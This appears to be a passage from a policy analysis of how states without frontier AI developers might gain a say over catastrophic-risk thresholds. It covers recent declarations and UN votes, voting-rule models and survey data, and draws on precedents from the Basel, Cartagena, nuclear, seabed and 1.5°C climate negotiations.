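France had not signed the Call at its launch, but on 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced another text. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

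The counts differ again. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed six states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and ten companies, including the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Dutch government's list, published that morning, hours before the article, includes all three states and dates all nine signatures to 9 November, so late signing does not seem to explain the difference. The official list is safer to cite. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

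CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which helped run the Global Call for AI Red Lines, complained that the declaration is too weak. The complaint is fair, because the signatories set no deadline, no penalty and no shared limit for risk. Developers promised to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, but did not say what would oblige them to use those mechanisms.

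The Paris text is weaker on thresholds than the Seoul statement of two and a half years earlier, in which governments at least planned to identify when risks become severe. The Paris signatories promised to follow "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". For OpenAI and Anthropic, that presumably means mainly American authorities. A strict reader could take this as endorsing the present arrangement, in which other states wait while home states supervise their own companies.

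Some of the commitments would still help a claimant. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that outsiders could compare models. They also recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and early signs of serious harm, but only went as far as "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The governments also recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". They wanted to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. A state that bases its claim on externalities can quote this passage to Britain and Japan, though it concerns accountability for damage, not how much risk to allow.

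Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. They are natural first contacts for a claimant, because they accepted the idea of an international institution in September and committed to practical work on evaluation in November. Going by the Call's original list, France, Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain signed only at Paris. They may have had no objection to the Call beyond its timing or authors, but a claimant shouldn't assume they support an institution with any role over thresholds until they say so.

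### The vote on Russia's resolution

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The draft was not about international control of AI, so the vote doesn't show which governments support such control.

According to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, Russia's draft UN resolution on AI supported the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue and affirmed the UN's central coordinating role. It also stressed technology transfer, linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and the gap between rich and poor countries. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, adds that the draft had 13 paragraphs, left out military uses, and had Belarus,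 Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. None of the provisions in these accounts would set a capability threshold or give anyone a vote on one.

The reasons delegations gave also had little to do with catastrophic risk. EconoTimes, drawing on the UN's press release, reports that the United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft would influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Norway, one of the two founders of the Call for Control, voted against the draft two months after the Call's launch, so a vote against the draft does not reliably identify an opponent of AI limits.

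The 79 supporters also had mixed motives. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful role both in using AI and in setting its rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates that the General Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said the supporters all wanted a digital future not dictated by a few states and corporations. Russia wrote the draft and Sputnik belongs to the Russian state, so his statement is better evidence of Russia's message than of what Mexico wanted.

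Earlier decisions on the same UN bodies show how much support depends on a text's author and wording. The Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, as the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) records. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, over strong American objections, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). In November, 57 governments voted against Russia's text. Most of them probably objected to the text itself, or to the fact that it was Russia's, rather than to the panel.

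The UN recorded 47 abstentions, while Chumakov gave the number as 42. Either way, the 79 supporters were about 41 percent of the UN's 193 members, so Russia cannot claim that most states endorsed its text. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

### China's offer

China has appealed to many of the same governments with an organisation of its own. Mills describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a Chinese proposal for a body that would coordinate policy and build skills and resources, particularly in the Global South. In October 2026 China published its "Xiong'an Vision", which favours UN-centred AI rules and more open-source cooperation. The stated aim is to give developing countries fair access to frontier AI and a voice in the rules.

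A government that wants chips, training and models may benefit from this, but one that wants a say over thresholds should ask whether that say would extend to Chinese developers. Coordinating policy does not by itself give governments the power to delay a release in Beijing, and Mills mentions no such power.

Open-source cooperation makes the question more pressing. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back or stop users from removing the safeguards. A country that receives an open model therefore takes on risk along with the technology and has no later chance to object. Members of the new organisation could reasonably ask for the right to see test results before a Chinese developer publishes the weights of any model above an agreed capability threshold. China's answer would show whether the offer gives them a real say.

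Other states should treat membership as weak evidence of a government's position. A country might join for the training courses and still want much stricter limits than China does. Similarly, a country that signs the Call for Control might still buy Chinese models.

### What civil society in the Global South wants

Domestic pressure can also change a government's position. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), written with the Global South Alliance for the Geneva Dialogue in July, presents the demands of civil society groups, which argue that a handful of American and Chinese companies control more than 90 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while people in the South supply cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water without the power to shape the result.

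The groups want an end to this "extractivism", action against corporate impunity, fairer rules for data, and public computing power on a global scale. They also want international AI cooperation to follow the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Under this principle, which comes from environmental law, all states share a duty to deal with a problem, but those that contributed more to it or have more means must do more.

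None of these demands is about catastrophic-risk thresholds. Home states could meet the demands on labour, data and computing power without changing who decides whether to release a dangerous model.

The groups do share one complaint with states that want a say over thresholds: the people harmed by AI have no power over it. The principle of differentiated responsibilities could connect the two agendas. Applied to thresholds, it gives a reason to make the largest developers and their home states pay for most of the testing. A foreign ministry that used this argument could gain support at home from people whose main worries do not include an engineered pandemic.

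### Getting a clearer answer

Actions that take effort or money are better evidence of a government's position than statements. A president can easily endorse "human control" of AI. Passing a law that requires evaluations takes political effort and may annoy companies, and sending trained specialists to every meeting costs money. Nigeria's draft duties therefore deserve more weight than its remark about paranoia, although they will deserve more still once they become law.

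A ministry can also ask other governments directly, as long as its questions involve a trade-off, since nearly everyone will agree that AI should be safe. It could ask whether a government would support a limit that made its own hospitals wait six more months for a model they wanted. It could also ask whether that government would keep pressing for a meeting of states if the United States offered its universities free computing time to drop the request. Diplomats may not answer frankly, but a refusal to answer is also informative.

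The surest method is to circulate a draft and see what other delegations try to delete. The Russian resolution was a poor instrument for this because it bundled the UN's role, technology transfer and digital sovereignty into one text, so that a vote for or against the whole revealed little about any part. A claimant could put access in one paragraph and thresholds in another:

> States should support shared computing centres and training in every region. When a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a listed capability threshold, its home state should inform all UN members and meet with them before the model's release.

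Bangladesh might accept the first paragraph and show little interest in the second. Barbados should want the second even without the first. Pakistan would probably want both, and would check that nobody could use the second to cut off its access to models already on the market. Under UN rules, a delegation can request separate votes on parts of a proposal, which would put these differences on record.

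There will be several chances to try this in 2027. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May, and Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency, wants a single set of global AI principles and standards, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he hopes to broker a global agreement. He did not join the Call for Control at its launch, so it would make sense to send him the second paragraph first.

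## Predicting whether wider participation tightens or loosens thresholds

If the governments that want a say over thresholds got one, they might agree on a limit stricter than those OpenAI and Anthropic set for themselves today, or on one laxer than the more cautious governments would like.

Wider participation may tighten thresholds because most states probably stand to gain little from frontier AI relative to the harm they risk, so each new member would tend to add a cautious vote.

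Wider participation could loosen the limit because poor countries may have the most to gain from AI. Delaying a malaria vaccine by a year causes many deaths in Nigeria and almost none in Switzerland. A government also votes according to the benefit it expects, which may be much larger than the benefit it gets. If ministers in the poorer state from the earlier example believed that AI would bring them a benefit of 5 instead of 0.1, they would accept a risk of 5 percent, even if most of the gains later went to shareholders in California.

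In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) ask what would happen if governments in the Global South decided that highly capable AI was crucial for their development. As a precedent, they cite the climate negotiations, where the belief that a low-carbon transition would slow economic growth influenced the rules.

### Five states and a vote

The outcome also depends on how states combine their votes, and on what happens if they do not agree. Suppose the highest risks that five states will accept are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 12 percent, and the last state hosts the frontier developers. All five agree on the estimated risk of each new model, and they vote on whether its developer may release it.

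With the same states and the same opinions, changing the voting rule changes the risk limit. If a release needs everyone's permission, the most cautious state decides, and no model with a risk above 0.1 percent gets through. The limit rises to 12 percent if a release goes ahead unless everyone votes to stop it, because the least cautious state then decides.

| Votes needed | Limit if a release needs that many votes to go ahead | Limit if a release goes ahead unless that many states block it |
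|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.1% | 12% |

Under simple majority rule, the state in the middle decides, so the limit is 1 percent whatever the default. The default matters more as the required majority grows.

Changing the membership has a smaller effect in this example. If two more states with a threshold of 0.1 percent joined, the limit under majority rule would fall from 1 to 0.5 percent. If the two newcomers accepted 3 percent instead, it would rise to 2 percent. But if blocking a release required unanimity, even a hundred cautious newcomers would not bring the limit below 12 percent, because the home state could still vote against blocking.

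Attendance can matter as much as membership. Suppose the two most cautious states cannot afford to send delegates, which leaves three. If a release still needs three votes to go ahead, all three must approve it, and the limit stays at 1 percent. If it still takes three votes to block a release, the home state would have to vote against its own developer, and the limit rises to 12 percent. Zambia's complaint about funding for delegates is therefore also about the threshold, at least where releases go ahead by default.

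A foreign ministry with a small staff should probably argue about the default before recruiting more members. Real delegates would also dispute the risk estimate, so a government that lost the argument over a 1 percent limit could still claim that a model's risk was 0.9 percent.

### Who agrees to the voting rule

The other four states can outvote the home state only if it has joined the body and accepted the voting rule. The home state has little reason to accept a rule that would lower its limit from 12 percent to 1 percent.

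In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal called this problem the law of the least ambitious programme. When an agreement needs every significant party's consent, and each party judges it only on its merits, the parties will do no more than is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Applied strictly to the five states, the law predicts a limit of 12 percent, which the home state would have accepted without a treaty.

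But the law holds only under certain conditions, which Hovi and Sprinz examine in detail in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*. Underdal himself later added that a state has an effective veto only if the agreement cannot do without it. Other states could go ahead without Argentina, for example, but a threshold treaty that left out the United States would not restrain OpenAI.

States also rarely judge an agreement only on its merits. In the 1980s, the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants under a unanimity rule. Britain, the most reluctant member, gave way after other governments isolated it by compensating its allies. The United States would be harder to isolate over AI, because it depends less on any international body than Britain depended on the Community. The best inducement might be a matching limit on China, since each home state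 worries about what the other will do if it holds back.

Unanimity can also protect a strict limit once states have adopted it. After the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, any permanent member could veto lifting them. Similarly, if the five states adopted a limit of 1 percent and required unanimity to change it, the most cautious state alone could block an increase to 2 percent. The home state could still leave the treaty, so this protection depends on how strong its reasons for staying are.

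Even the order of votes can matter. Suppose two states negotiate under unanimity. One wants a limit of 1 percent and the other wants 5 percent, but both prefer either limit to none. If the chair calls a vote on 1 percent first, the second state can safely reject it, knowing that the first will then accept 5 percent. If the vote on 5 percent comes first, the first state can reject it and get 1 percent. A claimant that wants the stricter limit should therefore try to have the weaker proposal voted on first. This fails if the other side can credibly threaten to walk out, as a home state often could.

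Majority rule is less common than the table might suggest. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47 percent of the decision rules written into the agreements and 79 percent of those that states actually use. A right to vote can still influence a negotiation that never reaches a vote, but a claimant may not get the 1 percent limit even if the treaty allows majority decisions.

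### Whether a smaller group would be stricter

If reluctant states weaken agreements, one answer is to leave them out. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that international agreements that start with few members tend to end up requiring more of their members than those that start with many. In the example, the three most cautious states would settle on 0.5 percent by majority vote, and admitting the other two would raise the limit to 1 percent. Political scientists call this the trade-off between breadth (how many states join) and depth (how much the agreement requires of them).

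In *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, Victor (2006) recommended overcoming Underdal's law by limiting climate agreements to the most important countries. For AI, those countries are the United States and China, which are also the states most likely to accept a high risk, so an agreement limited to them would probably set a loose threshold. A group of the three most cautious states would set a strict one but would have no developers to apply it to.

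A deal between the two home states would still be an improvement, because each would have to consider the harm its developers might cause the other. Suppose they received 80 percent of the world's benefits from frontier AI. They have about 21 percent of its population, so they might bear about 21 percent of the harm. If the world should accept a risk of 1 percent, the two together would accept nearly 4 percent (80 ÷ 21). That is well below the 12 percent in the earlier example, but nearly four-fifths of the harm would fall on people outside the deal.

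Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, rejects the trade-off for many kinds of agreement. He shows that it comes from assuming all members must adopt the same policy. If two countries are keen to clean up a shared sea and a third is reluctant, the first two gain nothing by polluting more to match the third. All three can sign, with a looser limit for the reluctant one.

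In one of Gilligan's examples, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, 6 in total. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to about 3.5, and a treaty among all five reduces it to about 2.2. The first four also cut their pollution further when the fifth joins, because its cuts give them more to gain from an agreement. Gilligan had to assume that the treaty fails unless every invited country signs. Otherwise, the fifth would do better by staying out and enjoying the cleaner water.

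The same reasoning could apply to AI if home states accepted different limits. Suppose there were three home states, each with developers that now impose a 12 percent risk of catastrophe. Two would accept a limit of 1 percent, but the third would accept nothing below 5. If the risks are independent and developers go right up to their limits, the total risk under each arrangement would be:

- 14.3 percent if all three adopt the same 5 percent limit
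- 13.8 percent if the two cautious states adopt 1 percent and leave out the third
- 6.9 percent if the two adopt 1 percent and the third adopts 5.

The countries in Gilligan's model care only about pollution, but the United States and China also care about which of them is ahead. An American president would find it hard to defend a rule that let Chinese companies take five times as much risk as American ones. If rivalry means that home states will accept only identical limits, the trade-off between wide participation and strict limits returns, and the most reluctant home state sets the limit for all of them.

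Gilligan's historical evidence is also open to question. He points out that the founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, invited protectionist countries such as India without worrying that they would weaken it. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, argue that both the agreement and the WTO became less effective at increasing trade as they gained members. They blame consensus decision-making, which suggests that the voting rule caused at least some of the decline.

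None of this gives a strong reason to keep out states without frontier developers. Kenya has no frontier developer to restrain, so admitting it would not require anyone to loosen a limit unless the rules gave it a veto over new restrictions. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, point out that an agreement's depth has several dimensions, and Kenya's membership might affect each differently. A wider group might accept a higher risk threshold but insist on more inspections, which could be safer than a strict threshold that nobody checks.

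### What surveys can and cannot tell

Predicting a real vote would require knowing each country's threshold, but the large international surveys measure attitudes to AI in general. For the most recent, the polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April. Respondents said how far they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence" have more benefits than drawbacks. In separate questions, they said whether these products made them excited and whether they made them nervous.

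The table gives simple averages of the country results, grouped by the World Bank's 2025 income categories.

| Countries | More benefits than drawbacks | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 middle-income | 69% | 67% | 49% |
| 20 high-income | 47% | 42% | 51% |

People in the poorer group are much more hopeful than those in the richer one, but almost as nervous. In India, 79 percent are excited and 63 percent are nervous, so many must be both. This fits the idea that poorer countries differ from richer ones more in the benefit they expect than in the harm they fear. But the survey included no low-income country, and South Africa was the only African country. Ipsos's samples in middle-income countries also tend to be more urban, educated and connected than the general population.

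A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covering about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found a similar gap. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, half of the people in emerging economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 38 percent in advanced economies, where 37 percent thought the opposite. The public expected both national and international regulation.

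In June 2026, the British firm Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. It asked whether AI would make things better or worse for respondents themselves, for society and for the next generation (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). In the United States, 31 percent expected AI to make society better and 40 percent worse. Nigerians were the most optimistic about society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, according to GZERO Media (2026). Many respondents also said that scenarios in which AI "takes control" were a major source of anxiety.

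Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the results. Pew Research Center (2025) asked adults in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 outside the United States, to weigh their excitement against their concern about the growing use of AI in daily life. Concern outweighed excitement everywhere except Israel and South Korea, according to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*. Someone who told Ipsos that she was both excited and nervous would have had to tell Pew which feeling was stronger, or that she felt both equally.

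Many respondents also knew little about AI. Futurism reported that, in the same survey, about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 14 percent in India and 12 percent in Kenya.

Even a perfect survey of attitudes to AI would not reveal people's thresholds, because their attitudes also depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Suppose a teacher in Lagos expects a benefit of 1 from a new model and would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, so her threshold is 0.1 percent. She is enthusiastic because she thinks the real risk is 0.01 percent. An accountant in Toronto expects a benefit of 20 and would also lose 1,000, so his threshold is 2 percent. He is alarmed because he thinks the real risk is 5 percent. She would appear more optimistic in the survey, although her threshold is twenty times stricter than his.

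Public attitudes are a poor guide to policy in the two main home states. China is the most positive of the 32 countries Ipsos surveyed, with 85 percent seeing more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while the United States is near the bottom with 38 percent. If governments' thresholds followed public attitudes, the United States would be among the world's strictest regulators.

People who expect a catastrophe don't necessarily want to do much about it. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

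Survey questions about regulation are closer to the subject, but they still don't measure how much risk people would accept. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, asked people in several countries, "Which aspects of life should AI regulation protect?" Respondents could choose three. Human rights came first in every country, ahead of economic well-being and national security. This helps a government decide what to emphasise at home, but someone who puts human rights first might accept a catastrophic risk of 0.1 percent or one of 10 percent.

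The trust questions are more useful to a state claiming a say. Across the countries Pew Research Center surveyed, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 27 percent trusted China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Southeast Asians are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. People can therefore be optimistic about AI and still prefer not to leave the rules to the United States or China.

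A government could survey its citizens to measure their threshold directly. It might describe a model that would bring new medicines a year sooner, and tell each respondent a different, randomly chosen probability that the model would contribute to a disaster killing a million people. The threshold would be the probability at which support for release fell below half. The estimate would be rough, because people find very small probabilities hard to compare.

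### Two cases where outsiders wanted strict rules

Past treaties are better evidence than surveys, because governments had to give something up to get what they wanted. In 1988, Nigerians discovered thousands of drums of Italian toxic waste in the port town of Koko. The next year, governments negotiated the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. African states wanted a complete ban on exports to poorer countries, but they got a rule that exporters needed the importing state's written consent.

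Many of these states thought consent was too weak, since a company could bribe an official or mislabel the waste. Wider participation then tightened the rule. In 1994, developing countries, backed by Greenpeace and the Nordic states, persuaded the convention's members to end hazardous waste exports from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to the rest of the world. Members turned this decision into the Basel Ban Amendment in 1995, despite resistance from Australia, Canada and other industrialised countries.

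But the amendment took effect only in December 2019. It needed ratification by three-quarters of the members, and for years they disagreed about whether to count the members in 1995 or the current ones. Counting current members would have made the target harder to reach each time a country joined the convention without ratifying the ban. In 2011, members agreed to use the 1995 figure. The European Union had applied the ban in its own law long before the amendment took effect, while the United States has never joined the convention.

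The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which covers trade in living genetically modified organisms, followed a similar course. Most developing countries imported genetically modified crops or expected to, and wanted the right to refuse them. The main exporters formed the Miami Group: the United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, collapsed in February 1999 when the exporters rejected the draft, and governments reached a compromise in Montreal eleven months later.

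The importers won strong terms for seeds. An exporter must obtain a country's consent before first sending it modified seeds for planting, and the country may refuse even if the scientific evidence is uncertain. The exporter may not treat a failure to answer within 270 days as consent. The exporters won a weaker procedure for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing, which made up most of the trade. The United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina then stayed out of the agreement.

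Argentina, Chile and Uruguay were developing countries too, but they sided with the United States because they exported the crops or hoped to. A country's place in the industry predicted its position better than its income did. This supports the first prediction for AI, since most poor countries have no frontier developer. It also suggests that a country could change its position if it acquired one.

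Countries that import waste or seeds could get strict rules for their own territory without persuading exporters to change what they did at home. Nigeria can turn away a ship carrying waste, and Kenya can refuse modified maize while Argentina grows it. A limit on catastrophic risk from AI has to apply where the developer is, because neither Nigeria nor Kenya can refuse its share of the risk from a pathogen that someone designs elsewhere with an American model.

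### Two cases where access mattered more

In the 1960s negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and wanted help with nuclear power in return. Mexico and others pressed for stronger wording on this help than the Americans and Soviets had proposed in 1967. Article IV of the 1968 treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

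This made later restrictions harder to justify. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the treaty sets no limit on enrichment. Iran has long cited Article IV to defend its programme. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that suppliers stop selling enrichment equipment to countries without working plants, many developing countries objected that this would deny them their rights.

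An AI treaty could have the same problem, because a model that can design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen. If the treaty promised every member the most capable models in return for supporting a threshold, members might later resist lowering it. A safer bargain would promise access to models below the threshold, along with medicines and other products of the more dangerous models above it.

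Access to wealth also dominated the negotiations over mining the deep seabed. In 1967, Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the seabed beyond national borders as the common heritage of mankind. Developing countries took up the idea mainly because they wanted a share of the revenue, the technology and the decisions. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, concluded in 1982, gave them an International Seabed Authority with its own mining enterprise. The convention also capped seabed production. The cap would have reduced mining, but its purpose was largely to protect prices for land-based producers such as Zambia and Zaire, not to protect the ocean. A 1994 agreement removed the cap and the duty to transfer technology to win over industrialised countries.

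The Pacific island states have since split over the environmental risk. In 2021, Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of a Canadian mining company, used a clause in the 1994 agreement to give the Authority two years to finish its mining rules. The Authority missed the deadline. Palau and Fiji launched an alliance for a moratorium in 2022, and about forty governments now support a pause or a ban. Nauru and Palau both have small economies, but Nauru hopes to earn money from mining, while Palau depends on tourists who come to see its reefs.

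Offers of chips or data centres could split a coalition on AI thresholds in the same way. Under the Authority's rules, a mining plan recommended by its expert commission goes ahead unless two-thirds of the voting members of its 36-member Council reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's interest groups. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days. Under a similar rule for AI, a home state would need to win over only a few allies to get a dangerous model released, even if most governments opposed it.

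## Changing a limit inside an existing treaty: small islands and 1.5°C

The countries that did most to tighten the limit on global warming produce well under 1 percent of the world's greenhouse gases. They negotiate as the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), which has about 40 island and low-lying coastal members, including Barbados, Tuvalu and the Maldives. In 2009 the large emitters favoured a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, while AOSIS wanted 1.5°C. In 2015 almost every government adopted a treaty that contains both figures.

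The islands were in much the same position as states without frontier AI developers, since they could not regulate or tax the activity that endangered them. But the large emitters already belonged to a climate treaty, which gave the islands an important advantage.

### The review clause

The UN climate convention of 1992 aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it doesn't define how much warming is dangerous. The European Union adopted 2°C as its limit in 1996, and the figure gradually became the usual benchmark.

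At the Copenhagen summit in December 2009, AOSIS called for a limit "well below 1.5 degrees". According to Common Dreams (2015), an American news site, more than 100 nations backed its slogan, "1.5 to Stay Alive". African governments had their own reason to join, because average global warming of 2°C could mean 3°C or more in Africa.

These countries were a majority of the convention's members, but a majority was not enough because the members have never agreed on voting rules and so decide by consensus. A small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, wrote an accord based on 2°C. Tuvalu and several other states objected, and the conference merely "took note" of it. The accord did call for an assessment by 2015 that would consider 1.5°C.

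A year later, in Cancún, the members made 2°C their official goal. They also recognised a need to consider strengthening it, including to 1.5°C, and scheduled a review for 2013 to 2015. AOSIS thus accepted a limit it considered unsafe, but had a scheduled chance to argue for a lower one. Bolivia rejected the package as too weak, but the Mexican chair ruled that one country could not block a consensus and declared it adopted.

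This clause was much more useful than an ordinary promise to keep a policy under review. Because it mentioned 1.5°C, nobody could later rule that figure out of order. It also referred only to strengthening the goal. The deadline was well timed too, because governments decided in 2011 to conclude a new climate treaty by 2015.

### Experts on the record

In 2012 the members created the structured expert dialogue, a forum for the review. Over four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015, more than 70 experts took questions from governments. UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), written for the convention's members by the two people who ran the dialogue, counts about 260 questions and more than 330 answers.

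Many delegates asked questions they already knew the answers to. They would cite a page from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, and ask one of its scientists to confirm a finding, which put it on the official record. Singapore did this to establish that some risks that looked moderate as a global average were already catastrophic in its region.

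Chris Field, an IPCC scientist, told the first session that science alone could not define dangerous warming. Governments also had to decide which harms to avoid, for whom, with what probability, and in what kind of future world.

The scientific case for 1.5°C was thin, because few researchers had studied the effects of that amount of warming. At an IPCC meeting in March 2014, St Lucia asked for a line at 1.5°C on the panel's best-known chart of climate risks, and France and Germany supported the request. Other governments objected that drawing one would amount to recommending a policy. The governments approved the chart without any lines, even at 2°C. A year later, the dialogue's leaders conceded that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust" than the science on 2°C.

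But they also made this matter less by rejecting the idea of 2°C as a "guardrail" that keeps everyone safe, since 0.85°C of warming was already doing serious damage. They proposed a "defence line" instead, which governments should push as low as possible. AOSIS then only had to show that 1.5°C was less dangerous than 2°C, which was much easier than proving that 2°C was dangerous and 1.5°C was safe, as a guardrail would have required.

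In June 2015 Saudi Arabia and others blocked an agreement to send the dialogue's conclusions to the negotiators of the new treaty, according to Climate Action Network's *Remember the Science* (2015), a campaigners' newsletter. But the dialogue's report was already public, so any delegation could quote from it.

### Paris and the 2018 report

AOSIS still needed support from large emitters. During 2015 Tony de Brum, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, brought together an informal group of ministers that became the High Ambition Coalition. It went public during the Paris summit in December, with support from the European Union and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The United States, Canada and Brazil joined before the summit ended, but China and India did not.

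The European Union and the United States joined because they wanted countries to revisit their pledges every five years and follow common reporting rules, and they expected China and India to resist. Having the most vulnerable countries on their side made these demands harder to dismiss as a rich countries' agenda. In return, AOSIS gained powerful support for mentioning 1.5°C.

Article 2 of the Paris Agreement sets the aim of holding warming to "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The 1.5°C aim is weaker, because a government can miss it and still truthfully say that it made an effort. Neither aim specifies how much any country must cut its emissions. Each government writes its own pledge, which the treaty does not oblige it to meet.

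The Paris conference also invited the IPCC to report on 1.5°C by 2018, which meant that much of the evidence for the limit came after countries had agreed to it. The IPCC found that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C, and by more than 99 percent at 2°C. It also found that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

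That December the United States, under a new president, joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to let the climate conference "welcome" the IPCC's report. In 2021, after the US presidency had changed again, the conference resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C.

### Which causes mattered

Scholars disagree about how much credit the expert dialogue deserves. *1.5 To Stay Alive?* (Benjamin and Thomas, 2019) describes a long struggle led by AOSIS but attributes the inclusion of 1.5°C mainly to the dialogue. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) emphasises politics, arguing that the target began in the negotiations and the IPCC endorsed it afterwards, so that climate science and politics came to depend on each other.

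AOSIS was demanding 1.5°C more than three years before the dialogue began, which supports Cointe and Guillemot's account of where the number came from. But Benjamin and Thomas could still be right about how it got into the treaty. The dialogue's leaders recommended keeping warming "well below 2°C", and Article 2 uses those exact words, though negotiators could have found them elsewhere. UNFCCC's *Periodic Review* calls the review "a contributing factor", which is easier to defend than "mainly".

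Comparing the summit where AOSIS lost with the one where it largely won helps to separate the causes.

| | Copenhagen, 2009 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral standing | Islands faced a threat to their survival | The same |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus |
| Evidence on 1.5°C | Very little | More, but still thin |
| Scheduled review | None | Completed that year |
| Large emitters in support | None | European Union, United States, Canada and Brazil |
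| Outcome | 2°C | "Well below 2°C", with efforts towards 1.5°C |

Moral standing and the consensus rule can't explain the change by themselves, because AOSIS already had both in Copenhagen. But it probably still needed them. Few ministers want to tell a country publicly that they can accept its disappearance, and this must have helped AOSIS gather more than 100 supporters.

The consensus rule helped both AOSIS and its opponents. It gave small states some power to hold up the Copenhagen accord, but it also let Saudi Arabia obstruct the expert dialogue's conclusions. It did not help Bolivia, which was alone, because a right to block is most useful to a group too large for the chair to overrule.

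Two summits are too few to show whether the review or the large allies mattered more. Other things had also changed by 2015, most importantly that the Paris Agreement left each country free to choose its own cuts. Binding national quotas for a 1.5°C limit would have been very expensive for the United States, but voluntary pledges committed it to little. The stricter limit therefore fits Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme better than it first appears to, because the least enthusiastic governments could accept a number that did not bind any of them individually.

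### What the islands gave up

AOSIS also wanted help with "loss and damage", meaning climate harm that countries cannot adapt to, such as land lost to the sea. A binding 1.5°C limit could have strengthened claims for compensation, because crossing it would have been evidence that other countries had failed to protect the islands.

The Paris Agreement has an article on loss and damage, but the United States insisted that the decision accompanying the treaty state that this article provides no "basis for any liability or compensation". Many observers say the islands accepted this sentence in exchange for US acceptance of 1.5°C, though the official texts do not link the two.

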